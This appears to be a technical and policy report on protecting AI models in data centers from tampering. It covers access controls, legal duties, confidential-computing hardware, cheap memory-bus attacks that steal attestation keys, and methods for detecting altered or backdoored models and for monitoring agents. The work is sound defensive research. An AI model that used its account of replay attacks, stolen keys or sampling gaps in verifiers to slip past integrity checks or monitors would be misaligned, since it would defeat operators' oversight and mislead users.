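| Escorted visits | Altered parts or devices that a visitor attaches to a server | Contractors who work remotely |
| Inspection of delivered hardware | Altered firmware and components from suppliers | Changes hidden inside a chip |
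| Separate GPUs for each customer | Bit flips caused by a co-tenant | Untrusted programs that the customer runs |
| Clean copies for recovery | Lasting damage to data, weights, prompts and software | Changes made before the copy |

Giving each person and program only the access they need, known as least privilege, takes little effort and prevents many unapproved changes. An inference server needs to read the model's weights but never to change them, and a technician who replaces disks doesn't need an account that can open the files. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends treating the storage that holds checkpoints as one of the most sensitive systems in a data center. The think tank compared widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models, and found that the standards don't sufficiently cover the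 integrity of checkpoints.

Requiring two people to approve a change is the main defense against a dishonest employee. If one engineer in 1,000 were willing to sabotage a model, the chance of picking two such engineers at random would be one in a million. The real odds are worse because a saboteur may be able to choose a friendly or busy reviewer. The system also has to enforce the rule, because employees may otherwise bypass review, as one at xAI did when changing Grok's prompt. Reviewers can notice an odd sentence in a prompt, but they can't read a new set of weights, so they can only confirm that its hash matches the version that passed testing.

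The rule has to cover executives too. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

Like NVIDIA, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends putting management controllers on an isolated network. Preventing access is especially important in AI data centers because most traffic flows between machines inside the building, in volumes that the usual inspection tools may not be able to handle.

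Operators can start inspecting hardware by checking its firmware against hashes from the manufacturer. Staff can also open a sample of machines and compare the circuit boards with a trusted reference. Operators can get more help from suppliers if they ask early. An opinion article in CyberScoop proposes that supply and construction contracts cover the origin of hardware, firmware updates and the disclosure of flaws, and set clear consequences if espionage or sabotage involves a supplier. But only a few companies make AI accelerators and their networking equipment, so most buyers have little leverage to demand such terms.

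Clean copies make recovery possible. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, NIST's draft calls for protected backups of critical AI assets and regular tests of them. Restoring a finished model takes minutes or hours, but going back to an earlier point in a training run can be very expensive. If a company used 100,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, losing two weeks of training would cost about $67 million. A company that found signs of tampering would therefore be under pressure to decide that they were harmless. It would help to decide in advance what evidence should trigger a restart.

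### Three sets of recommendations

Three policy studies propose ways to get companies to adopt such measures. They disagree about how much of the necessary technology already exists.

Lee thinks the technical needs are generally well known and that the problem is getting companies to act on them. Lee's framework divides a data center into six layers: hardware, networks and storage, models and data, software, physical access, and geopolitics. Each layer needs technical measures, company policies that require them, and government incentives. For example, to guard against malicious software from suppliers, engineers would test the software, company policy would allow only tested software into the data center, and the government would give contracts only to operators that follow approved practices. Lee also suggests tax breaks and access to federal land for operators with strong security.

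The framework is a useful reminder that someone needs the authority to require a technical fix, but it doesn't specify which measures protect integrity. One of Lee's main examples, a shielded enclosure, would keep spies from picking up electromagnetic signals from the hardware, but someone could still edit a checkpoint.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on input from 21 experts. It recommends a security standard specifically for AI data centers, which would start with current best practice and later add protection against the most capable states. It also calls for research funding, for companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses, and for Western countries to stop buying key components from China. As an example of poor information sharing, it cites OpenAI, which chose not to tell the authorities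 about a significant breach in 2023 because the company believed the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

The IAPS study considers sabotage, but it singles out eavesdropping on hardware, tampering with parts before installation, and theft of weights. Of these, only tampering could change a model. The study also leaves out the decisions developers make when they build and release models, which is the category where data poisoning and prompt changes mostly belong.

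Banerjee and Aarne focus on integrity and are the least confident about existing technology. They regard the detection of poisoned data in huge datasets, and the protection of large training clusters from top state attackers, as unsolved research problems. Their four recommendations are:

- The government should organize trial attacks on AI companies, with intelligence agencies testing the computer systems and private specialists trying to poison models on separate test equipment.
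- NIST should write voluntary standards that cover integrity as well as secrecy, in three levels. The first would address attackers with about ten people and $1 million, and the last would address those with about 1,000 people and close to $1 billion.
- AI developers, data center operators and security agencies should share information about threats, with legal protection so that reports of poisoning don't raise antitrust problems.
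- Government research agencies should fund work on detecting altered models, securing infrastructure and safely using models that nobody can fully trust.

The trial attacks would begin with one or two volunteer companies. By the third year, they could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts.

Lee is right about finished files, since signing, access control and backups are mature and an operator could introduce them now. But Banerjee and Aarne are right about training, where even a diligent company has no proven way to show that nobody interfered. A standard of the kind IAPS wants could require those measures immediately, without waiting for the research on training.

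### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses tampering most directly in Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, credit or law enforcement. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoning of training data and pre-trained models.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment delays sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include Article 15. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for AI used as a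 safety component in products such as medical devices. The deadlines were moved mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Article 55 doesn't specify how much protection is adequate and, unlike Article 15, doesn't mention poisoning. The provider of a leading chatbot therefore already has a legal duty to secure the data center that hosts it, but the specific duty to guard against poisoning will apply later and only to high-risk uses.

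In the United States, most of the relevant federal guidance is voluntary:

- *AI Data Security*, the joint guidance from May 2025 on signing data and recording its history, is mainly for organizations that use AI, including government agencies and defense contractors.
- Guo and Tomlinson's draft of July 2026 analyzes threats to AI data centers from insiders, suppliers and firmware, and recommends that a person approve any model before it goes into service. It leaves buildings, staffing and supply chains to a separate effort, and acknowledges that there are no established standards specifically for AI data centers.
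- NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from October, includes least privilege and clean recovery copies. But it is about AI agents that exceed their instructions on their own, and it treats the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as a different kind of problem.
- NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft classification of attacks and countermeasures, is open for comment until December 18, 2026.

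Companies that want US government business must meet some security requirements. Lee lists a Defense Department program that requires contractors to protect sensitive information, and another that assesses the security of cloud services. In January 2025, President Biden ordered companies that wanted to build AI data centers on federal land to submit security proposals, but President Trump revoked the order that July. Trump's AI Action Plan offers federal land without such a condition and, according to Lee, mentions high-security standards only for data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies.

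California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification and theft. It doesn't prescribe any particular protection, and an intruder could change data or software instead of weights.

Developers' promises also differ in whether they address theft or integrity. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is mainly about theft, and a company could meet such a standard without checking that its servers run the approved model. NVIDIA's signatures let customers check a model's integrity themselves, but only up to the moment they load it. After the Grok incident, xAI also made a promise about integrity, saying it would publish its prompts and enforce review, but the published prompts later turned out to be incomplete. A more useful promise would cover the weights, prompts, templates and adapters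 in service, and let an outside auditor verify them.

### Cost and speed of construction

The most common objection to these measures is that they slow people down. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their proposals reduce productivity enough to keep companies from adopting them. For example, they suggest dividing work on data filters among teams so that few insiders understand the whole system, but acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and would concentrate power in those few.

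Very high security can also make a data center unsuitable for most customers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that protects the integrity and secrecy of models, partly through links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. RAND says such centers could be built with proven technology, but their software is fixed, their connections are limited and few people may enter. These limits would make them impractical for a company that changes its chatbot every week. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

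According to a Lava Labs report described in SecurityWeek, companies are building AI data centers faster than they are securing them. A company that delays a large site for months to improve its security may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. IAPS says companies also tend to spend too little on security because part of the harm from a breach falls on other companies and on national security.

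These objections are stronger against some measures than others. Hashing a checkpoint takes minutes, and a second person can approve a prompt in the time it takes to read it. An operator can add both checks to a data center that is already running. Separate management networks, secure rooms and supplier contracts are harder to add later, and IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper. The pressure to build quickly is therefore a poor reason to leave files unsigned, but it is a real obstacle to measures that must be planned before construction begins.

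## Can hardware protect a running model from someone inside the building?

A server's administrator can normally read and change everything in its memory, including a model that passed every signature check before loading. Confidential computing is hardware isolation meant to protect a running program from the machine's operator and host software. It protects a model much better against an administrator with only software access than against a technician who can open the server.

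### From a key in the chip to a running model

The protection starts with a private signing key that intruders can't rewrite. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses such a key into each of its Blackwell GPUs during manufacturing, and no software, firmware or host system can read it. This key and the circuits that use it are the root of trust, on which every later check depends.

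*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that secure boot allows a GPU to run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that the hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. The main processor checks its startup software in a similar way, stage by stage.

Secure boot accepts anything with a valid signature, which may include an old version with a known flaw. So the hardware also measures each piece of firmware and software it loads by taking a hash of it. In attestation, it signs these measurements and sends them to an outside verifier, which compares them with a list of approved values.

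If they match, a key server releases the key that decrypts the model's weights. The model then runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor and the host's operating system from accessing it. NVIDIA's GPUs need a processor that supports this technology, either through Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP, a newer form of SEV, because it adds protection against changes to memory.

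### Loading one model

Suppose a developer rents servers from a cloud company whose staff it doesn't fully trust. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a way to load the model that works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, stores the file with the cloud company and keeps the key on a key server elsewhere.
2. The rented server starts and creates a confidential virtual machine with a GPU attached.
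3. A small program inside the virtual machine asks for the key and sends signed evidence from the processor and the GPU.
4. A verification service compares the evidence with the approved measurements. It can pass the GPU's part to NVIDIA and the processor's part to Intel.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key into the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

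A tampered server would usually fail at step 4, before it received the key. But some changes stop the process earlier, and others don't stop it at all:

| What the intruder changed | What happens |
|---|---|
| GPU firmware, without NVIDIA's signature | Secure boot doesn't run it |
| GPU firmware, replaced with an old signed version | Attestation fails if that version is no longer approved |
| The operating system or serving program inside the virtual machine | The measurements don't match, so the key server withholds the key |
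| The host's hypervisor or operating system | The model may still load, but the isolation should keep the host out |
| The encrypted weights file | The model fails to load if the developer included a signature or similar check |
| A library, before the developer approved the software | The model loads normally |
| The training data | The poisoned model loads normally |

Withholding the key protects the weights better than it protects users, because an intruder who can't decrypt the real model could still start a different one on an ordinary server and connect it to the gateway. To prevent this, the gateway or the user's device must also send requests only to servers that pass attestation. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or computer, the user's device checks the server before sending any sensitive data.

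The process also depends on whoever controls the key server and the list of approved measurements. A developer's employee who can add an entry to that list could get an altered serving program accepted. The list therefore needs the same two-person approval as the weights.

Once the model is running, attached devices can reach only the memory pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared. The GPU also blocks the server's baseboard management controller from reaching a customer's data, and disables its own debugging port. This should block attacks like the one Garland announced, in which Eclypsium and NVIDIA altered a model through a compromised device. Co-tenants can't use Rowhammer on the GPU either, because each GPU belongs to a single virtual machine.

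NVIDIA acknowledges that the isolation doesn't fix flaws in the program it protects, that the operator can still shut the program down, and that network connections between programs need their own encryption. A system prompt loaded from an ordinary database would also be outside the protection, even if the model runs inside it.

### Why an intruder could still change encrypted memory

Encryption keeps an intruder from reading memory, but it doesn't necessarily prevent changes. Server processors encrypt main memory in blocks of 16 bytes. In simplified form, the encrypted block *c* is

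*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *m*)

where *E* is the encryption function, *K* is a secret key, *a* is the block's address and *m* is its contents. If an intruder overwrites part of *c* without knowing *K*, the processor decrypts the block into 16 random-looking bytes. In a model with 16-bit weights, this would scramble eight weights, which could wreck the model but not steer it.

A replay gives the intruder more control. Since *c* depends only on the key, the address and the contents, an old copy of *c* written back to the same address decrypts to the old contents. The intruder could, for example, restore a system prompt that the operator had replaced since the server started, even without being able to read it.

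Detecting changes takes integrity protection. The processor can store a tag *t* with each block:

*t* = MAC(*K*, *a*, *m*, *n*)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a kind of fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. The processor computes it from the contents of a memory block and *n*, the number of times the processor has written to that block. If an intruder changes the block, the MAC no longer matches. If the intruder restores an old block and its old MAC, the check still fails because *n* has increased. This works only if the processor keeps *n* where an intruder can't change it. Doing so for hundreds of gigabytes of memory takes space and time, and current server processors don't do it.

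AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and prevents any other software, including the hypervisor, from writing to that page. Intel's TDX marks which blocks of memory belong to a protected virtual machine, and can also store a 28-bit tag with each block, which a random guess would match about once in 268 million tries. Both guard against changes and replays by software on the host, but neither uses counters, so a device attached to the memory's wiring could still replay old contents.

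The link between processor and GPU has stronger protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a tag on every message and a counter that both ends increase after each message. The receiver checks each tag using its own count, so a message that an intruder records and resends fails the check.

| Part of the server | Are the contents encrypted? | What guards against changes and replays? |
|---|---|---|
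| Main memory, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Ownership table, against host software only |
| Main memory, Intel TDX | Yes | Ownership marks and optional tags, but no counters |
| Link between processor and GPU | Yes | Tags and counters |
| Links between GPUs, Hopper in eight-GPU mode | No | Restricted access only |
| Links between GPUs, Blackwell | Yes | Probably tags and counters as well |
| GPU memory | No | Restricted access only |

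Hopper is the generation before Blackwell. NVIDIA left out encryption between its GPUs in this mode to improve performance.

The last row may surprise readers of NVIDIA's publications, which use the phrase "memory-encrypted AI workloads". Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the encryption covers main memory and the links, but the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. High-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the GPU, so it has no exposed socket where someone could insert a device. Its error-correcting code doesn't provide integrity protection, because it uses no secret key and only repairs accidental errors.

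### How much it slows a model down

In confidential mode, the GPU can't fetch data directly from the virtual machine's private memory, so the processor encrypts the data and copies it to a shared area called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU collects it. The GPU then calculates at full speed, so the slowdown depends mainly on how often a program sends data or commands between the processor and the GPU.

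NVIDIA tested Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on its B300 GPUs. Confidential mode reduced the tokens produced per second by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on how long the requests were and how many arrived at once. Performance averaged about 96 percent of normal, which is a small loss, but it reached the "up to 98%" that NVIDIA advertises in only two of the 14 settings tested.

Verma and Drean found a much wider range of slowdowns. On B300s, the delay between tokens increased by only about 1 percent with serving software that NVIDIA had adapted. With vLLM, a popular serving program without such adaptations, it increased by about 30 percent on a busy server and more than doubled on a quiet one. They ran most tests only once. Both work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference and so has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

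Much of the difference comes from how the programs wait. After each token, the processor reads the result back from the GPU. Normally it can prepare the next step during the transfer, but in confidential mode vLLM has to stop until the encrypted transfer finishes. The adapted programs do the waiting in a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program.

Loading a model also takes longer in confidential mode, though not enough to matter. The processor sent data to the GPU at up to 55.7 gigabytes a second in ordinary mode and up to 15.0 in confidential mode. At those speeds, a terabyte of weights would take 67 seconds to load instead of 18.

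Training loses more speed. Verma and Drean fine-tuned two models on eight GPUs each, and throughput fell by 18 and 21 percent when they updated all the weights. It fell by 32 and 30 percent when they trained only an adapter, because each step involves less calculation but nearly as many commands. If a $100 million training run lost 20 percent of its throughput, it would need 25 percent more GPU time, which would cost about $25 million.

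These tests don't show how much overhead confidential computing would add to a run with tens of thousands of GPUs. Operators would also have to protect the traffic between servers, because the isolation described here doesn't cover most of it.

### Which companies use it

AI companies already use confidential computing with customers. NVIDIA reports that Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute from its own data centers to Google Cloud, where it uses Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. NVIDIA also says Dell and SpaceXAI use the technology to protect SpaceXAI's models on customers' premises. Google offers its Gemini models on customers' premises in a similar way. According to IT-Online, Google's setup is meant to keep anyone from viewing or modifying users' prompts and fine-tuning data, so it is intended to prevent tampering as well as protect privacy.

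Most of these projects aim mainly to keep users' data private or to prevent theft of the weights. The same isolation makes a running model harder to alter, but the announcements don't include tests of that or the share of each company's requests that the protected servers handle. When a model runs on a customer's premises, its developer can't control who enters the room.

### Cheap devices on the memory bus

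The memory bus is the wiring between a processor and its memory modules. Someone with physical access can insert an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its socket. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), researchers used one to record which memory addresses a protected program accessed. The addresses revealed the program's pattern of activity, but not the contents of its memory.

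Three academic studies went further in 2025, using cheap equipment. *Battering RAM* came from KU Leuven in Belgium and British universities, and *WireTap* and *TEE.fail* came from teams led by Georgia Tech and Purdue.

| Study | Type of memory | Approximate cost of the device | What it undermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | DDR4 | $50 | Memory protected by SGX, an earlier Intel technology, and attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
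| *WireTap* | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The secrecy of SGX's attestation key |
| *TEE.fail* | DDR5, used in newer servers | Under $1,000 | The secrecy of attestation keys for Intel's TDX, and a defense that hides patterns in SEV-SNP's encrypted memory |

These attacks relied on the weaknesses described above and did not break the encryption. The same contents at the same address always produce the same encrypted block, and the processor has no counter that would reveal a replay. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the cheap DDR4 device also evaded a check that the server runs at startup.

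A stolen attestation key is the most serious result for a model's integrity. Whoever has the key can sign false evidence for a server with no isolation. The key server would then release the weights to a machine whose operator can change anything, and users' software would send requests to it. *TEE.fail* showed that this also undermines the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the processor they are attached to. The studies did not go on to bias a language model's answers, but with the isolation gone, an attacker could use the same methods as on an ordinary server.

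Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind were outside their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are designed to stop. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP had already excluded attacks on the memory bus of a running machine. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but they list protection against basic ones, such as those using interposers on DDR memory, as a goal. *TEE.fail* used such an interposer two months after that version of their paper.

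The makers' position is reasonable for a company that runs its own guarded data center, but much less reassuring for a developer that chose confidential computing because it doesn't trust the people in the building. To insert an interposer, though, an intruder normally has to switch the server off, open it and start it again. An operator that investigates unexplained restarts and inspects servers after maintenance would therefore have a good chance of finding the device.

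Attackers may not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes using software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. AMD derives its attestation keys from this secret, so a server with outdated, vulnerable firmware could pass as updated. The study covers an older generation of processors, but a remote administrator might be able to carry out this kind of attack.

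According to the same study, AMD has introduced defenses against only some attacks on memory. A fuller solution would probably require new memory modules. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes modules with their own secret keys and certificates from the manufacturer. Each time the server starts, the processor and the module would agree on a new shared key and a starting count. They would then authenticate the traffic between them, so an interposer could not change or replay it unnoticed.

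*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a way to show a customer which data center its confidential virtual machine runs in. This would make it harder to use a key extracted from a processor in someone's workshop, but it wouldn't stop a technician who works at the approved site.

### What NVIDIA announced in October 2026

On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run models on whole rented servers while keeping the cloud company outside the protected area. NVIDIA's earlier confidential computing mainly used virtual machines or containers. The Chinese outlet Jiemian News reports that the new option combines hardware isolation, attestation and access controls, and that developers manage the software themselves. The AI company Cohere plans to use it in its Model Vault service.

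This suits a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which rents computers from several companies and may want its own staff to control everything above the hardware. But it puts more software inside the protected area, all of which must be trustworthy. The developer's employees can still make harmful changes. The cloud company's technicians can still open the servers, and the announcement does not describe a new defense against devices on the memory bus.

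NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to more of its large systems. On Hopper and Blackwell servers, one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs. VentureBeat reports that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. One such rack can run most models in service, but it is only a small part of a large training cluster.

On the same day, NVIDIA launched the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which addresses a different danger. It restricts what AI agents can do and monitors them from a data processing unit, the BlueField-4. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that the system can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary. That could limit the damage from an agent whose model someone had altered,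 but not from a chatbot's slanted answers.

Monitoring agents from a separate card makes sense because an intruder who controls the main operating system can't simply switch the monitor off, though one who took over the card might be able to.

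## Can tampering be detected from a model's behavior?

A model's answers depend on its weights, its prompt, the contents of memory and every program that runs between prompt and answer, so testing the answers could reveal a change that checks on files and hardware missed. Ordinary monitoring is a weak form of such testing. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that accidental faults in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

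### How many tests it takes

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that *n* random tests include at least one such request is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance, testers need:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Behavior that appears on one request in a million takes about 3 million tests to detect. Software can send that many, but it also has to recognize the bad answers. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000, staff would have to search through about 300 false alarms to find about three real cases.

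The formula assumes that the tests resemble the requests that cause the behavior, but a deliberate trigger may never appear in random tests. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a trigger phrase that is four tokens long in a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A random string of four tokens would match it about once in 5.8 × 10^18 tries. Even millions of clean test results, which would be good evidence against a common fault, are therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor.

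A slant without a trigger appears in ordinary answers, but each answer may look reasonable. Testers have to compare how often the suspect model and a trusted copy give a certain kind of answer. If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers needed from each model is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference. Suppose the trusted copy recommends one of two suppliers 50 percent of the time and the altered model does so 52 percent of the time:

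*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) / 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

A shift to 60 percent would take only about 385 answers from each model.

These figures apply only if testers already know which question to ask. If they checked 1,000 subjects this way, an unaltered model would produce about 50 false alarms. To make even one false alarm unlikely, they would need a stricter threshold and about 30,000 answers per subject, or 30 million from each model.

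### Watching for any change

Testers don't need to guess which subject the tampering affects if they look for any change in the model. Most edits to a model's weights slightly alter its token probabilities, even on unrelated inputs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They compared the average of ten samples from the original model with the average of ten from an altered version.

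Across 290 altered versions of five models, the method had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that a test gives an altered case a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but adapter training was harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, the method needs token probabilities, and only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, return them.

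For services that return only text, Chauvin and colleagues later used inputs for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's top choice. At the lowest randomness setting, tiny calculation differences determine which token the service returns, so it varies between requests. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the service then returns only one of them. This method reached an AUC of 0.9. The team monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests to a different model.

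An outside customer can't easily distinguish an approved update from an attack, but the data center's staff can because they know when they changed the model. They can also test each server separately, whereas a customer's question might never reach an altered server.

These methods can sometimes reveal a backdoor without activating it, because planting it may have changed other answers slightly. But they would miss an altered chat template until its trigger appeared. They also require a baseline from before the tampering.

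### Checking which model a service runs

Another approach compares a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the weights it claims to use. *One Token Is Enough* (Gao et al., 2026) reports that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't statistically match those from the original weights. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since providers often compress models or change settings to save money.

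Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to allow for such differences. Their test calculates how surprising each answer is to the trusted model:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t*, *H*ₜ is the average surprise expected there under the trusted model, and σₜ² is the variance. The test first finds the randomness setting that best fits the whole batch of answers. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3 and flags the service if there are more of them than legitimate settings would normally produce.

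In audits of 200 answers each, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time on 26 honest services. When another model wrote 10 percent of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in the worst setting, which used long answers from the previous version of the same model.

A subtly altered copy would probably resemble the original more closely than the previous version did, so this test is better suited to detecting a swapped model than a slight bias. It might also catch some prompt changes. One service openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent of those with long ones.

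### Why honest GPUs disagree

The most direct check would be to rerun a request on separate hardware and compare the answers. These often differ even when nobody has interfered, because computers round numbers after each calculation.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but they split long sums differently depending on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are processing.

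The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights was given the same request 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although it was set to always pick the most likely token. Special software can make results repeat exactly on identical equipment, but many services use several kinds of GPU.

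### Recomputing a sample of answers

Karvonen and colleagues allow for rounding by checking each token separately. A model normally adds random numbers to its token scores, then chooses the token with the highest total. If the service and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same numbers, so only rounding can make them disagree about a token when the service is honest.

The verifier feeds the request and the finished answer into a trusted copy. If the service chose token *c* and the trusted copy would have chosen *v*, the difference is:

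δ = (*ℓ*ᵥ + *Tg*ᵥ) − (*ℓ*_c + *Tg*_c)

In this formula, *ℓ* is the model's score for a token, *g* is the random number from the seed, and *T* controls how much randomness matters. If the tokens match, δ is zero. If they differ because of rounding, δ is usually small, but it is large for a token that the trusted copy would hardly ever choose. Because the answer already exists, the verifier can process all its tokens together, often at three to five times the throughput of generating the answer.

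Over 98 percent of tokens matched between runs without tampering. The method detected a model with weights compressed to four bits with an AUC above 0.999, using no more than 300 tokens. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the researchers allowed for differences between two kinds of GPU, their standard score missed some very small changes in one model. Using the same kind of GPU for the service and the verifier solved this.

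These tests covered faulty settings and compression, not backdoors. A triggered backdoor should be easier to notice if it makes the model write something the trusted copy wouldn't. Recomputing real requests also avoids having to guess the trigger. If staff recomputed a random 1 percent of traffic and the trigger appeared in 300 requests, they would have a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of them. But storing requests for these checks would reduce users' privacy.

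The verifier must build its input from the approved system prompt and template. If it reused the text that an altered server gave the model, the trusted copy would produce the same slanted answer and the check would pass.

### Commitments to the computation

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that fixes a set of data, so nobody can later substitute different data without failing a check. A server can commit to the intermediate results of a calculation and then prove that it did selected parts correctly. This lets a customer check the work without running the whole model.

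Proving every step is still too slow for a chatbot. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. Researchers have therefore turned to proving only samples.

In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor sends requests that look like ordinary ones and demands proofs for them afterwards. The prototype slowed the server by about 1 percent. If a provider cheated on 10 percent of requests and the proof exposed only 1 percent of the altered answers, each audit would have a one-in-1,000 chance of catching the provider, and about 3,000 audits would give a 95 percent chance. By the same calculation, a 95 percent chance of catching an intruder who altered one answer in a million would take 300 million audits. Guo and colleagues designed the system for providers that cheat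 to save money, and they exclude attackers willing to spend extra computing power.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, consider a broader attacker. The server may alter weights, intermediate results, prompts or finished answers, or run a cheaper model, and then commit to the false results. It can't break the cryptography. Their check works in four steps:

1. The server answers the request and commits to the intermediate results of the model's layers.
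2. The verifier chooses which results to inspect, after the server can no longer change them.
3. The server reveals those results with a proof that they belong to the commitment.
4. The verifier recalculates them from the approved weights, allowing a small tolerance for rounding.

The proof in step 3 treats the results as values of a polynomial *f*. If *f*(*a*) = *y*, then *f*(*x*) − *y* is exactly divisible by *x* − *a*. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*² + 1, then *f*(2) = 5, and *f*(*x*) − 5 equals (*x* − 2)(*x* + 2). A false value for *f*(2), such as 6, would leave a remainder. The actual scheme uses polynomials with several variables and hides the rest of the data.

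The team compared its method with zkLLM, which proves the whole calculation, and TOPLOC, which compares a fingerprint of the model's last layer. The test model, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, took 10.2 seconds to answer.

| Method | Attacks detected | Extra time for the server | Time for the verifier | Does the verifier need a GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 100% | 803 seconds | 3.95 seconds | No |
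| TOPLOC | 82.59% | 0.141 seconds | 0.081 seconds | Yes |
| TensorCommitments | 96.02% | 0.099 seconds | 0.012 seconds | No |

TensorCommitments added 0.97 percent overhead for the server and 0.12 percent for the verifier, which is low enough for routine use. But because the verifier checks only a sample, it can miss a change. When the attacker knew how the verifier chose its checks, 4 to 11 percent of the attacks that changed an answer went undetected, depending on the verifier's settings. The method also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers that must then be destroyed. If that setup is compromised, the commitments no longer prevent substitution.

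### Searching a model for a backdoor

Investigators who suspect a particular model can test it with a scanner like the one Tanveer (2026) built in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. The scanner tries rare and special tokens, looks for unusual internal activity and checks whether the output contains suspicious commands. If a clean copy is available, it also compares the two models' weights.

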